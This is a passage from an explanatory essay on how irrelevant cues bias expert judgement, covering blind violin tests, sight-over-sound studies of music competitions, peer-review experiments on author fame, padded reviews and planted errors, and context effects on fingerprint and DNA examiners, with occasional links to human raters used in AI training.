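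To hide the instruments' identity, the researchers had the violinists wear modified welders' goggles and play in a dim hotel room during an international competition in Indianapolis. The researcher who handed them the violins also wore goggles, and a dab of scent under each chinrest masked the smell of old wood.

After 20 minutes with all six violins, each player chose one to take home. Thirteen chose a new violin and eight an old one. The most popular was a new violin, chosen by eight players, and the least popular was a Stradivari from about 1700, chosen by one. When the researchers asked whether the chosen violin was old or new, seven players said they had no idea, seven guessed wrong and three guessed right. One player who had picked a new violin, and who went on to win a prize in the competition, answered, "I hope it's an [old] Italian."

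The violinists' preferences were not very stable. Before the 20-minute session, each of them had tried ten pairs of violins, spending one minute on each instrument. Unknown to them, one pair appeared twice. Only 11 of the 21 chose the same violin both times, about as many as chance would produce. Fritz and colleagues suggest that either the violins were about equally good or a minute is too short to judge one.

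*Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014) addressed two fair objections to the previous study, its hotel-room setting and its small number of instruments. Ten renowned soloists tried 12 violins, five of them by Stradivari. Each soloist had 75 minutes in a rehearsal room and another 75 in a 300-seat concert hall. Six of the ten chose a new violin for an imaginary concert tour, and the soloists as a group could not tell old from new better than chance.

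Many players believe that a Stradivari sounds quiet up close but carries unusually well in a hall. Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*, tested this with 55 listeners near Paris and 82 in New York. Soloists behind a screen that let sound through played three new violins and three by Stradivari. Both audiences judged that the new violins carried better, and the New York audience, the only one to give its preferences, also liked them more.

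In a further test near Paris, seven soloists played their own violins, so the results can't be explained by players being unfamiliar with their instruments. The listeners included makers, musicians and critics. Of their 273 guesses about whether a violin was old or new, 122 (44.7%) were correct. The errors were systematic for two of the violins, with most listeners judging an old violin to be new and a new violin to be old.

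The players' belief about quiet violins may have misled them even when they wore goggles. Four soloists near Paris chose the same Stradivari as their favourite. They rated it higher for how well it would carry than for how loud it seemed, while two soloists who preferred other violins gave it about the same rating for both. In the hall, the Stradivari carried less well than the best new violins. Fritz and colleagues suggest that some players assume a quiet violin they like must carry well. The sample is very small, but the mistake resembles that of the wine experts who smelled oak in a black glass and then found red fruit.

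Blinding doesn't remove every source of bias. One of the researchers, Joseph Curtin, makes violins, another works for a string manufacturer, and the team helped select the instruments. For the first study they picked the new violins that impressed them most, but they had to use the old ones as the owners lent them and couldn't even change the strings. A different set of old violins might have done better. The selection doesn't as easily explain the failure to tell old from new, because a distinctive old Italian sound should have been audible in most of the old instruments.

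The three studies are good evidence that players and audiences cannot reliably hear the difference that the famous names are supposed to make. But none of them had a sighted test, so they don't measure $b$, the number of points a violinist would add on learning that the instrument was a Stradivari.

### Silent clips of the finalists

In all these experiments the irrelevant cue was a label or the look of a product. A musician's movements are less clearly irrelevant, because concert audiences come partly to watch. Chia-Jung Tsay, who had entered many classical music competitions, noticed that her results seemed to depend on whether the judges saw her or only heard a recording, according to the Harvard Gazette's *The look of music*. In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), she tested how well people could pick the winners of ten competitions from six-second clips of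 the three finalists in each.

In Tsay's experiments, novices who watched silent video picked the winner 46.4% of the time. Those who only heard the clips were right 28.8% of the time, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Professional musicians did much the same, at 47.0% with silent video and 25.7% with sound alone. In another experiment Tsay reduced the videos to moving outlines, and viewers still picked the winner 48.8% of the time. Most people expected sound to be the better guide. When Tsay offered a cash bonus for correct answers and a choice of recordings, 58.5% chose sound alone.

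Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating this. Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, ran three experiments. The first used nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips and found the same effect, though it was smaller. The second used new clips, mostly of comparable performers, and showed only the winner and the runner-up. People who watched without sound did no better than guessing. The third paired winners with competitors eliminated in earlier rounds, and sound was clearly a better guide to who had won than silent video.

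The most recent attempt, *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026), controlled the clips more tightly. It used four violin competitions in which the winner and two other semi-finalists had played the same passage, filmed from a similar camera position. The 104 participants picked the winner about half the time from silent video, and did little better than chance with sound.

| Clips | Guessing | Silent video | Sound only | Video with sound |
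|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay's three finalists, novices | 33.3% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% |
| Tsay's three finalists, professionals | 33.3% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% |
| Tsay's clips, repeated in 2018 | 33.3% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| New clips, winner and runner-up | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Winner and a player from an earlier round | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
| Three violin semi-finalists, matched clips | 33.3% | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% |

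Researchers disagree about how to interpret the second of the 2018 experiments. Mehr and colleagues call it a failed replication because silent viewers scored no better than chance. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*, reanalysed the data and found that silent viewers still did significantly better than listeners. Both findings are correct, but the viewers came out ahead only because the listeners did worse than chance, which is a much weaker result than viewers picking winners more often than chance.

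Vogt and colleagues describe a plainer failure, in which another group tried to repeat Tsay's later experiment with ensembles using her own clips. The 96 participants scored 35.0% on silent video, against 46.4% in the original. The six-second clips are very short, but longer ones may not help much. In his undergraduate thesis, *Sound Judgment* (2014), which preceded his work with Mehr, Scannell used 60-second clips and found that students could not reliably pick the winner from sound, video or both.

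Tsay's results for video with sound give reason to doubt her conclusion that people depend primarily on what they see when they judge a performance. If sight dominated, people who could both see and hear should have chosen much like those who watched silent video. Instead, the novices scored 35.4%, which was closer to the score for sound alone, and the professionals' score was closer still. The violin study found the same pattern, although in the 2018 repeat of Tsay's experiment the score for video with sound was nearer to the score for silent video. These results suggest that people who can both see and hear a performance use both senses to judge it.

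### When the contestants are nearly equal

Much of the disagreement is explained by which performers were in the clips. The finalists of a major piano competition are all superb, and six-second clips of them may sound almost equally good. A visible difference can then decide a listener's choice even if the listener gives it little weight.

In the first section's example, the cue is worth 6 points and random error has a standard deviation of 5. If two performances are equally good, the one with the cue wins 80% of the time. If the one with the cue is 20 points worse, it wins only about 2% of the time. An experimenter can therefore make the same bias look decisive or negligible by choosing how closely matched the contestants are.

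Chiba and colleagues tested this explanation in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. They asked 155 people in Japan to pick the winner from pairs of performers in competitions for piano and for the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese stringed folk instrument. Half the pairs consisted of the winner and the runner-up, and the other half consisted of the winner and someone who had placed much lower.

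As they had predicted, sound became more useful relative to sight on both instruments when the gap in quality was larger. They had also predicted that sight would beat sound for close pairs, which was clearly true only on the piano, and that sound would beat sight for unequal pairs, which was clearly true only on the shamisen. They point out that Tsay had found almost no difference between sight and sound in youth competitions, where players vary more in ability.

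An article in The Conversation similarly concluded from the original study that looks may decide hard cases even for experts, while most people still judge most music by its sound. This claim is more modest than Tsay's and fits the later evidence better. It is still worrying for AI training, where raters often compare several answers from the same model to the same prompt. Many of those answers will be close in quality, so a small preference for length or confidence can decide a large share of the comparisons.

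Musical experience has not consistently protected listeners from being swayed by what they see. Tsay's professionals did no better than her novices, and Mehr and colleagues found no link between scores on a test of musical hearing and success at picking winners. *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators' musical experience and auditory-visual integration* (2025), a study of Japanese school brass bands, found an advantage for silent video only among musicians who did not play in brass bands. The brass band players may have known what to listen for, but subgroup results like these are often unstable.

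Vogt and colleagues found something closer to the loudspeaker result. People with more experience of the violin or viola, and people with better self-reported musical perception, were more successful when they could only hear the clips. Neither experience nor self-reported perception predicted success when there was a picture, even with the sound on. Perhaps the picture distracted these listeners from things they would otherwise have heard. The study used four competitions and included only 12 professional or semi-professional string players, so the result needs further research before it can be relied on.

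### Agreeing with the jury

In all of these competition experiments, an answer counted as correct if it matched the original jury's choice. Tsay's interpretation, quoted in WGBH's *How to win that music competition* (2013), is that the professional judges had "heavily overweighted visual information at the expense of sound". If so, silent viewers predicted the jury's choices well because they shared its bias, and their high scores are evidence of the jury's mistakes.

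The same scores could have other explanations. Better players may move differently because they are better, in which case viewers can learn something about the music from the movement. Tsay told WGBH that sight conveys passion, involvement and creativity, and that these are part of a high-quality performance. So whether movement is an irrelevant cue depends on what the competition is meant to reward. The clips could also have favoured the winners by accident. Mehr and colleagues noticed that camera angles, clothing and the view of the performer's hands varied widely in Tsay's videos. Vogt and colleagues removed some of those differences and still found the effect, so camera work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

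The low scores for sound are just as hard to interpret. Professionals who could not hear any difference between the finalists would have guessed right a third of the time. In one of Tsay's experiments they were right only 20.5% of the time, so they must have tended to prefer the same losing players. They may have heard something the jury missed, or the six seconds they heard may not have been representative of the much longer performances the jury heard.

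A jury's decision is a rating ($R^{\text{human}}$ in the notation of Wen and colleagues), and none of these experiments measured quality ($R^*$) separately. Tests of how well a reward model predicts raters' choices have the same limitation. To learn whether the music juries were wrong, researchers would need to have a second panel of experts score the full performances several times by sound alone, then compare those scores with the original results. The experts would also have to agree beforehand on whether a pianist's movements should count.

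## Peer reviewers: author names, padded text and planted errors

Before a scientific journal or conference publishes a manuscript, it asks other researchers in the field to judge it. These peer reviewers are usually unpaid, and most have published research themselves. They recommend that the editors accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. They can read the whole manuscript and spend days on it, so they have far more to base a judgment on than someone listening to a six-second clip. Experimenters can also put a definite mistake into a manuscript and count how many reviewers notice it, which gives them the separate measure of quality that the music experiments lacked.

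### One paper, two authors

Vernon Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at Smith's institute, had 42 citations on Google Scholar at the end of 2021, compared with Smith's 54,000. The two wrote a finance paper together, which Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used in the experiment they report in *Nobel and novice*. A finance journal's editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Each reviewer saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's or no name. The paper had never appeared online, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

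The main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations did not name an author, so the name could not have influenced who agreed to take part.

| Name on the paper | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

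Compared with no name, Smith's name roughly tripled the odds that a reviewer would recommend something better than rejection, and Inoua's halved them.

Fame also attracted reviewers. Of all the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were milder than those who had accepted an anonymous one, which partly offset the penalty for his name. At a journal that names authors from the start, his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage was significant.

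Reviewers have some reason to consider an author's name, because a long record of good work is some evidence that researchers collected their data honestly, which nobody can check from the manuscript alone. But this can't explain the whole effect. Reviewers also answered six questions about the paper, and they gave more favourable answers to all six when they saw Smith's name. One of these was whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which a reviewer can judge by looking at them.

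The experiment used a single paper and an enormous gap in fame. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied more ordinary gaps, using 500 submissions to a conference on web search and data mining. They assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, by 1.58 for papers from a top university, and by 2.10 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A paper with a 30% chance of a positive review when the names were hidden would have about a 41% chance if reviewers saw a famous author's name, and about a 47% chance if they saw that it came from one of the four companies. Reviewers who saw names were no more generous on average, so they favored some papers and were harsher on others.

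Reviewers at WSDM say which submissions they would like to review. Those who could see authors' names picked fewer (19.9 on average, against 24.9 for those who could not) and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies.

The statistics have a more serious weakness. To separate bias from merit, Tomkins and colleagues measured each paper's quality by the average rating from its two blind reviewers, but those reviewers' ratings correlated at only 0.38. By the formula given earlier for wine panels, the average of two such ratings has a reliability of 0.55. If famous authors do write better papers, this measure captures only about half of their advantage, and the rest appears in the analysis as an effect of their names.

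Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) simulated this problem and others in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*. In their simulations, the test could report a bias more than half the time when the reviewers had none, although its designers meant to limit such false alarms to 5%. They did not conclude that the WSDM reviewers were unbiased, and they proposed tests that compare sighted and blind reviews of the same papers more directly.

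Other evidence for status bias doesn't depend on that test. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference that began hiding authors' names in 2018. The most prestigious authors' scores then fell, though other things may have changed at the same time. Tomkins and colleagues also describe an experiment by Okike and others, who invented a surgical paper, named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors, and collected 119 reviews. Reviewers who saw the names were more favourable.

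An older and larger experiment had less clear results. Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 economics papers to reviewers who either knew or didn't know who the authors were, and found no significant difference for authors at either the top or the bottom institutions. Status bias probably exists in many fields, but its size varies a lot, and the figures for a Nobel laureate are likely near the upper end.

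### Longer reviews with nothing new in them

Conferences also ask people to rate the reviews, partly to reward good reviewers and partly to see whether rule changes have helped. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether padding a review with useless text raises its rating at NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

The researchers chose ten reviews of ten different papers and wrote a longer version of each. To pad a review, they repeated its summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, turned the form's headings into introductory sentences, and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions in words. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding any criticism or praise. The 458 raters had reviewed other papers at the conference or supervised their reviewing. Each rated either the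 short or the long version of one review and could check it against the paper.

On a seven-point scale, the short versions of the reviews averaged 3.73 and the long versions 4.29. In random pairs of raters, where one saw the short version of a review and the other saw the long version, the long version got the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If people comparing two answers preferred the padded one at that rate, a reward model fitted to their choices would add about 0.58 to the padded answer's reward.

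The raters also scored four specific qualities, and the padded reviews got higher scores on all four. The largest increase, 0.83 points on a five-point scale, was for whether the review covered everything it should. Repeating a summary covers nothing new, so some raters may have judged coverage partly by the amount of text, and asking about each quality separately evidently did not prevent this. Supervisors, who generally have more experience, scored the padded reviews 0.39 points higher, and ordinary reviewers scored them 0.58 points higher, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two groups differ.

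This experiment provides some of the cleanest evidence of a length bias in experts, because the researchers controlled the content of the reviews. Outside an experiment, longer reviews are often better, so a correlation between length and ratings would prove little. The experiment is limited because the raters had volunteered, nothing depended on their scores, and none had reviewed the paper in question. Someone who knew the paper well might have noticed the padding sooner.

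A personal stake can bias a rater much more than padding does. Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. They found 418 pairs in which one author had rated a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper, the two reviews were similar in length, and people other than the authors had rated them about equally. The authors gave the favourable review 1.41 points more on average, two and a half times the effect of padding. They had nothing to gain from this, because the ratings could not change the decision on their papers.

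The raters also disagreed with each other about as much as reviewers of papers do. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the quality being rated, compared with the 50% that guessing would produce. OpenAI's contractors disagreed only slightly less often than these raters when they compared AI answers.

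### Two committees for the same paper

Reviewers' disagreements matter less if committees average them out. NeurIPS organisers have tested this twice, each time sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees that did not see each other's reviews.

In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger test in 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. The 23% figure looks low mainly because both committees rejected most papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected just over half.

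NeurIPS hid authors' names in 2021, so famous names are unlikely to explain much of this. Many papers were borderline, and the figure falls to 16% if we ignore disagreements over papers that the senior reviewers had marked as close calls.

Committees disagreed most about the papers they liked best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. Wine judges had the same difficulty with good wines. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 submissions with the citations those papers had received seven years later. Scores had no detectable relationship with citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores were cited more. The scores of accepted papers cover a narrower range, which by itself would weaken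 any correlation, and citations are a crude measure of quality. Still, Cortes and Lawrence, who had organised the 2014 conference, concluded that its reviewers were good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising good ones.

After correcting for some reviewers being harsher than others, they also estimated that about half of the variation in scores reflected quality as reviewers generally saw it, and half reflected one reviewer's own opinion of one paper. If those opinions were independent, the average scores of two panels of three should correlate at about 0.75, but the correlation between the two committees was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper discuss it and influence each other, which makes their agreement look like shared knowledge of its quality. In 2021 the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

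This noise has persisted. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates it from ordinary ICLR review scores between 2017 and 2025, without a second committee. As a check, the study simulated two committees of three reviewers and reproduced the disagreement at NeurIPS in 2021 almost exactly.

Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 papers by researchers at prestigious institutions to the journals that had already published them, replacing the names and institutions with invented, obscure ones. Three were recognised, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. The experiment had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under the original names, so it doesn't prove prejudice against unknown authors, although readers commonly think it does. If a second committee would reject half of all published papers whatever names were on them, it would reject at least eight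 out of nine by chance 2% of the time. At a more selective journal that rejected 80% on a second reading, this would happen 44% of the time.

More reviewers per paper would make decisions more consistent, but Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal, since two committees that only counted references would agree perfectly.

### Mistakes put there on purpose

To test reviewers' accuracy rather than their consistency, medical researchers have added errors to manuscripts and sent them out for review. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a later overview, nobody found more than five.

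In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. They sent out three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, which cites a test of this kind as a reason to consider automatic checks.

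These averages may make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has enough reason to reject the paper and may not list the other eight. The reviewers who did not recommend rejection are therefore more worrying, and they found fewer errors. The most commonly noticed error was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make its results worthless. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

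Several reviewers catch more errors than one reviewer does, provided they miss different ones. If each has a 30% chance of finding an error, three working independently will all miss it 34% of the time. If the error is obscure and each has only a 10% chance, all three will miss it 73% of the time. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were especially poor at spotting errors to do with a study's context. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another experiment with a fictitious manuscript, in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. At that rate, three independent reviewers would all miss the problem nearly a third of the time.

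Schroter and colleagues trained some of their reviewers face to face and gave others a package to study at home, but both kinds of training had only a slight effect. According to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, a non-profit group that promotes open reviewing, trained reviewers found more major errors at first, but the advantage had disappeared six months later, and they had become more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, puts the gain at about half an error, with trained reviewers finding 3.25 of nine and untrained ones 2.7. That estimate comes from one trial, and the reviewers at Cochrane have little confidence in it. The courses were also short, so they are a poor guide to what reviewers might achieve with months of practice and feedback, which is closer to how Harman trained its listeners.

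Hiding the authors' names does not help reviewers detect flaws. Godlee and colleagues concealed the names from some reviewers, who found no more of the weaknesses than the others did. They were also less likely to recommend rejecting the damaged paper, although this result was of borderline statistical significance. In a separate trial, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans found that hiding names made no important difference to the quality of reviews. An earlier trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), had found a small improvement, from 3.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, but people rated those reviews, and padding affects such ratings. Hiding the names removes a cue but, unlike hiding the loudspeakers, does not seem to make raters respond more to quality, since a reviewer still has to check the randomisation to find a fault in it.

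### Equations and a lecture about nothing

Reviewers who miss most of the errors in a paper must be judging it partly on something else, perhaps on whether it looks like the work of someone who knows the subject.

In 2012 the Swedish mathematician Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology, and asked them to judge the quality of the research. He had added a sentence to one abstract with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in its new context. People tended to rate the abstract with the equation more highly, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not show this effect. The study was an online survey about abstracts rather than real reviewing, and Eriksson could not assign people to degrees at random, but it is plausible that equations impress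 readers who can't check them. Specialists reviewing a paper that draws on another field may be unable to check much of it.

A well-known lecture from the early 1970s seems to support the same point. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor pose as "Dr Myron L. Fox", an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and speak about game theory in medical education. His lively talk mixed jokes, invented words and contradictions, and had almost no content. The 55 people who saw it live or on film were mostly educators and mental health professionals, and they rated it favourably. The study had no comparison lecture, so it could not separate the effect of his manner from the effect of his supposed credentials.

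Later researchers varied the delivery and the content of lectures separately. Reviewing their results in 1982, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry found that an expressive delivery greatly improved students' ratings but did little for their test scores, while more content did the reverse. In 2014 Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to students, who also rated Dr Fox highly but, when asked directly, did not claim to have learned anything. They had enjoyed the lecture without being deceived by it. This weakens the popular moral of the story and suggests that raters sometimes know more than their ratings show, and that the right question can bring it out.

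Real reviewers have accepted nonsense papers as well. *The Peer Review Process* describes SCIgen, a program students wrote to generate meaningless computer science papers, some of which conferences and journals published. A careful reader would have noticed that the papers were meaningless, so these cases are probably better evidence that reviewers didn't read them than that reviewers were fooled.

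### Papers whose authors may not understand them

Machine-written papers are now harder for a careful reader to dismiss. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI, with the organisers' permission, submitted three papers written entirely by its AI system to a workshop at ICLR. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and three papers are a small sample. A better test would copy the design of the padding experiment and give reviewers the same findings in human-written and AI-written prose.

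AI has since improved enough that a reviewer may receive a correct and important proof from someone who cannot explain it. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that works done almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at the major conferences in theoretical computer science, are becoming more frequent. A fluent paper full of sound technical detail is now much weaker evidence that its authors understand the subject than it was until recently, when such a paper was very hard to produce without that understanding.

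There are also far more papers to judge. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, from the organisers of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, puts submissions to ICLR at 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Conferences have responded in different ways. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers, or to one if the submission is by "new authors", who have never published at a major conference in the field. That rule makes a researcher's track record count before anyone has read the work. NeurIPS (2026) requires people to write the papers in its position-paper track, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and forbids reviewers there to use AI to write reviews. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, gives every submission an AI-generated review that looks for factual errors.

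STOC's 2027 rules go further and deal directly with authors who may not understand their own papers. The call for papers allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantial use, and it limits each person to five submissions. Every listed author must be human and is responsible for the work. Authors must post the paper publicly and submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and give the talk in person, covering the proof's main ideas and the difficulties it had to overcome. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

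The video requires authors to explain their proof, and a submitted paper no longer guarantees that they can. Giving a clear half-hour account of a proof is probably harder than submitting one, though an author could rehearse a script written by an AI model, and reviewers cannot question a recording. The video also gives reviewers new irrelevant cues. A confident speaker with a good accent may seem to understand more than a nervous one, and research on lectures suggests that delivery can affect ratings more than content does. STOC tells reviewers to ignore production quality, but they may still respond to the speaker. The risk is smaller than with Dr Fox, because the paper must contain the full proof, which reviewers or a computer can check separately.

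STOC has also stopped hiding authors' names, the cue that so strongly influenced the finance reviewers. The organisers want authors to stand behind their work, knowing who wrote a paper makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, and a video can hardly be anonymous. Public posting also lets reviewers use AI tools without breaking confidentiality. Despite these benefits, an unknown researcher with a remarkable proof may now face more suspicion than a famous one, particularly when reviewers are looking for signs that the author did not understand it.

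The new rules have not kept the number of submissions down. The two previous conferences each received about 800, and the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027, but the public list has 1,665. STOC describes the rules as experiments, but they apply to every submission, so no one will be able to tell from the results how much the names or the videos swayed the reviewers. The organisers also could not easily hide the names from half the reviewers, as WSDM did, because any reviewer can now look up a paper online and see who wrote it.

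## Fingerprint examiners and judges: case information and arbitrary numbers

Police and courts rely on experts whose mistakes can put an innocent person in prison. These experts often know details of a case that are unrelated to the sample they are examining, such as how serious the crime was or whether the suspect has confessed. An experimenter can therefore keep the evidence the same and change only what the expert is told about the case.

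The first such experiment on fingerprint examiners used the story of a famous FBI error. In March 2004, bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people, and investigators found a fingerprint on a bag of detonator caps. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, an FBI database search returned 20 possible matches, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had converted to Islam. Three FBI examiners were certain the print was his, and an independent expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in jail before Spanish authorities traced the print to someone else. One of the FBI examiners had known that a colleague had already declared a match, but he said he felt no pressure to agree.

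### Old matches with a new story

A fingerprint examiner compares a *latent print*, a mark left at a crime scene that is often smudged or partial, with a print taken from a known person. The examiner first decides whether the latent print is clear enough to use, then calls the pair a match, a non-match or inconclusive. Examiners have no numerical standard for how much similarity is enough, so they rely on their own judgement.

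Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested sometime in the following year but did not know when. For each examiner, the researchers retrieved an archived pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier in a real criminal case. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each participant their old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Participants had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background information.

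Only one of the five called the prints a match again. Three called them a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The experiment had no control group of examiners who saw their old prints again without a story, and some examiners might have changed their minds anyway. Dror and Rosenthal later estimated that examiners repeat their own earlier conclusions 89% of the time (*Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, 2008). If the other 11% change even without a story, at least four out of five examiners would change their conclusions in about one in 1,500 such experiments. Even if these prints were hard enough for 30% of conclusions to change, that result would occur only 3% of the time. The story almost certainly had an effect, but with only five examiners, its size is very uncertain. The result is compatible with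 a true rate of changed conclusions anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

The story was also unusually strong, because anyone who believed it would think they knew the right answer before looking. Dror and Charlton used milder stories in a follow-up, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006). Six examiners each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their own old cases. Some pairs came with routine case information, such as that the suspect had confessed or was in custody. Four of the six examiners changed at least one conclusion, and one of them changed three.

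The examiners changed four of their 24 conclusions on prints with a story and two of their 24 on prints without one, so the stories can't explain all six changes. If the stories had made no difference and the changes had fallen at random, at least four would have been on prints with a story a third of the time. The follow-up is therefore better evidence that examiners are inconsistent than that mild stories sway them.

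### A DNA mixture with and without the case

Courts generally regard DNA as more objective than fingerprints, and they are right when the sample gives a complete profile from one person. But when a sample contains DNA from several people, an analyst has to judge whether a suspect could be one of them.

*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used a DNA mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, and state law required evidence to corroborate his testimony. The original analysts concluded that one of the men he named could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same charts and technical details, but not the background of the case, to 17 other analysts who averaged about nine years' experience. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive,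 and one agreed with the original analysts.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers could not randomly assign analysts to hear the story, and the original analysts may have differed from the other 17 in training or guidelines. One of the 17 reached the original conclusion without hearing any story, so the original analysts could have done the same.

The disagreement among the 17 is harder to explain, because they all worked in one laboratory and followed the same guidelines. Laboratories differ from each other even more. Dror and Hampikian describe work by John Butler, who sent identical mixture data to many laboratories and asked how likely a match was to be a coincidence. The answers ranged from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in 1.18 quadrillion, a factor of nearly three billion. When judgements vary this much without a story about the case, such a story could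 easily influence them.

### Examiners tested against known answers

The experiments so far measured whether experts changed their minds or disagreed. To find out how often experts are wrong, researchers need to know each print's true source.

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each. The researchers chose difficult pairs, and found the non-matching ones by searching a database of 58 million people for close lookalikes. The examiners declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of usable prints from different people, or about 0.1%. They wrongly judged that 7.5% of the matching pairs came from different people, and 85% of examiners made at least one such mistake. More experienced examiners were not significantly more accurate.

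A newer test had similar results. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners on pairs from the FBI's current, larger database. False matches made up 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs, and wrong exclusions made up 4.2% of responses to matching pairs. Those responses include ones where the examiner considered the print unusable, so the 4.2% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 7.5%. One examiner made most of the false matches. In *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, To and Cuellar (2026) count 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs, so the 0.2% is about 23 false matches.

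Even a low error rate can make a large share of declared matches false if few of the pairs truly match. In the 2011 test, 59% of the comparisons of usable prints involved matching pairs, and 99.8% of declared matches were correct. If only 1% of pairs had matched, the same error rates would have made about a fifth of declared matches false.

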